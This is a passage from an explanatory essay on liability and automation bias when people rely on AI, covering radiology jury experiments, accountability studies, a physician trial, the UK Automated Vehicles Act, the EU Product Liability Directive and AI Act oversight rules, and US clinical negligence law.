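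Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so the difference could come from protection for doctors who follow the AI, a penalty for those who don't, or both. A 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein included that comparison, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in the brain, about 56% sided with the patient if the description didn't mention AI. The share was 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, but nearly 75% if the AI had found it. Most of the difference therefore came from a penalty for disagreeing with AI that was right.

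Slightly fewer participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, perhaps because the AI's miss suggested that the bleed was hard to see. When participants also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, the drop was larger, from half to a third. Elish's argument would instead suggest that the radiologist absorbs the blame when the AI also fails.

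Some of the penalty for disagreeing is fair, because an alert gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors see only cases in which the alert was right. If 90 of 100 alerts are false, a radiologist who rejects all of them will be right 90 times and risk a lawsuit over the other ten. Accepting every alert would be legally safer but could hurt patients. For example, someone having a stroke might not get a clot-dissolving drug because an alert falsely indicated a bleed.

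Radiologists can reduce the penalty by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The radiologist who read the scan twice had missed the bleed both times, so participants seem to have given credit for effort, although the study did not examine their reasons, according to an account from Penn State.

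In all these medical experiments, participants could blame only the doctor, not the software company or the hospital. The results therefore don't show whether people blame anyone else more when they blame the doctor less.

### Does being answerable make people check?

Blaming users might be worthwhile if the prospect of blame made them more careful. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that computer systems can weaken a user's sense of responsibility. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had earlier found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

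Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, unless they were accountable for their performance. This is weak evidence because there were only about 13 students in each combination of reliability and accountability.

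In the glass-cockpit experiment, though, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable did better, but this may only mean that careful pilots take their responsibilities seriously. Pilots answer to an airline and a regulator every day, so an experimenter can't add much to the accountability they already have.

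*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports a randomised trial with 96 Chinese physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change any diagnosis that differed from the AI's. Three groups read statements about how physicians and the AI's developers would share responsibility, and saw reminders as they worked. In the "dynamic" group, the reminder appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

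| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 |
| Physician and developers equally responsible | 49.6% | 38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. They may have assumed this already, since doctors normally are responsible. The confidence interval runs from 9 points worse to 10 points better, so the trial could also have missed a moderate effect. Equal responsibility seemed to reduce accuracy, though that result was not statistically significant, and it clearly made physicians' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility leave more of the work to the AI, but they didn't measure whether these physicians felt less responsible.

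The dynamic group did best, scoring 12.5 points higher than the group with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The improvement may have little to do with responsibility, since any reminder to think again during a disagreement might work as well. Both the dynamic and the equal group changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups. The dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to change, but the paper doesn't report how often the AI was right. The study had 24 physicians per group and involved no real patients or lawsuits, so it should be repeated before a hospital relies on the result.

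### The British law on self-driving cars

One test of a law is whether the party it holds responsible could have prevented the failure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, comes close to passing. It lets the government authorise cars that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, and makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for instance if it speeds, but remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts.

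The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user doesn't do so in time. Someone who has been watching a film can do little to prevent a crash two seconds after the request, so the act requires enough time for the handover. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

A driver using a Level 2 system gets no immunity, because the driver still has to watch the road. But the act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. This offence addresses a cause of overtrust that companies, rather than drivers, control.

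Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false or misleading safety information, and the penalties are higher if someone dies or is seriously injured. Official inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, as accident investigators do in aviation. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have not yet tested the immunity.

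### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by later updates under their control, which makes sense because they can still change the product after selling it.

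Because the company usually holds the evidence, the directive also lets a court order it to disclose what it has if a claimant presents a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. A court will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

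The directive departs from the power test in one respect, because a manufacturer's liability to a victim doesn't shrink when someone else also contributed to the harm. In Florida, Tesla owed the victims only its own share of their compensation. Under the directive, bystanders who proved that a defect had helped cause their injuries could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover the driver's share. This may be hard on a company that played a small part, but it protects victims when the driver can't pay.

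Patients may benefit less than crash victims. If a program misses no more cancers than its label states, a court may decide that it isn't defective. The patient would then have to show under national law that the doctor or hospital was negligent. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier in cases involving AI.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

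Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much ("automation bias"). A separate article requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

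Knowing about automation bias isn't enough to resist it. Wrong advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that human oversight cannot prevent every accident or error. A stronger rule would require companies to plant known errors in a trial, count how many the overseers catch, and publish the result.

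Article 14 directly covers medicine but not driving or aviation, because cars and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws. Lawmakers have postponed both Article 14 and Article 73 for medical devices until August 2028, and may still exempt these devices from both.

### Clinicians in the United States

Traditional legal doctrine places liability "squarely on the shoulders of clinicians", according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. Tobia and colleagues explain that US courts traditionally ask whether a doctor used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Neither standard automatically excuses a doctor who followed software's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues note that too few real negligence cases involving medical AI exist to study, so researchers rely on imaginary ones.

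Patients can also sue the hospital, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence, or the software's maker, by claiming that the software was defective. But the maker can argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who then made the decision.

Doctors have the power to prevent only some errors. A doctor can check a false sepsis alert against the patient's test results, but if the model misses a patient, as Epic's often did, the doctor receives no warning. The hospital could count the misses, and the company could fix the model. A rule that focuses mainly on the doctor gives neither enough reason to act.

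### The case for holding the human responsible

The main argument for keeping drivers and doctors responsible is that somebody needs a clear duty to act when danger arises. A driver who knows she will be held responsible for a crash has less reason to rely on the car to watch the road. She is also the only person who can act in the first few seconds of danger. The experiments with students suggest that accountability can make people check more, and Liu and Wu's trial suggests that sharing responsibility equally may make them less careful.

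One argument against putting all the blame on drivers is that a duty can't give people an ability they lack, such as the sustained attention that Bainbridge thought impossible. Drivers already risk prison and their own lives, yet many still look away, so more blame may do little to keep their eyes on the road. A carmaker can change thousands of cars with one software update, but it has less reason to do so if the driver takes all the blame.

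The two sides conflict less if shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. In Philadelphia, the Ford driver could have prevented the crash by staying sober, and Ford could have built a camera that detected the phone in her hand. A court can punish the driver while a regulator makes Ford fix its system. The physicians who were told that they and the developers were equally responsible may have felt entitled to check less. A driver could instead be told that watching the road is entirely her duty, while the law gives the carmaker a separate duty to build a system that detects when she stops watching.
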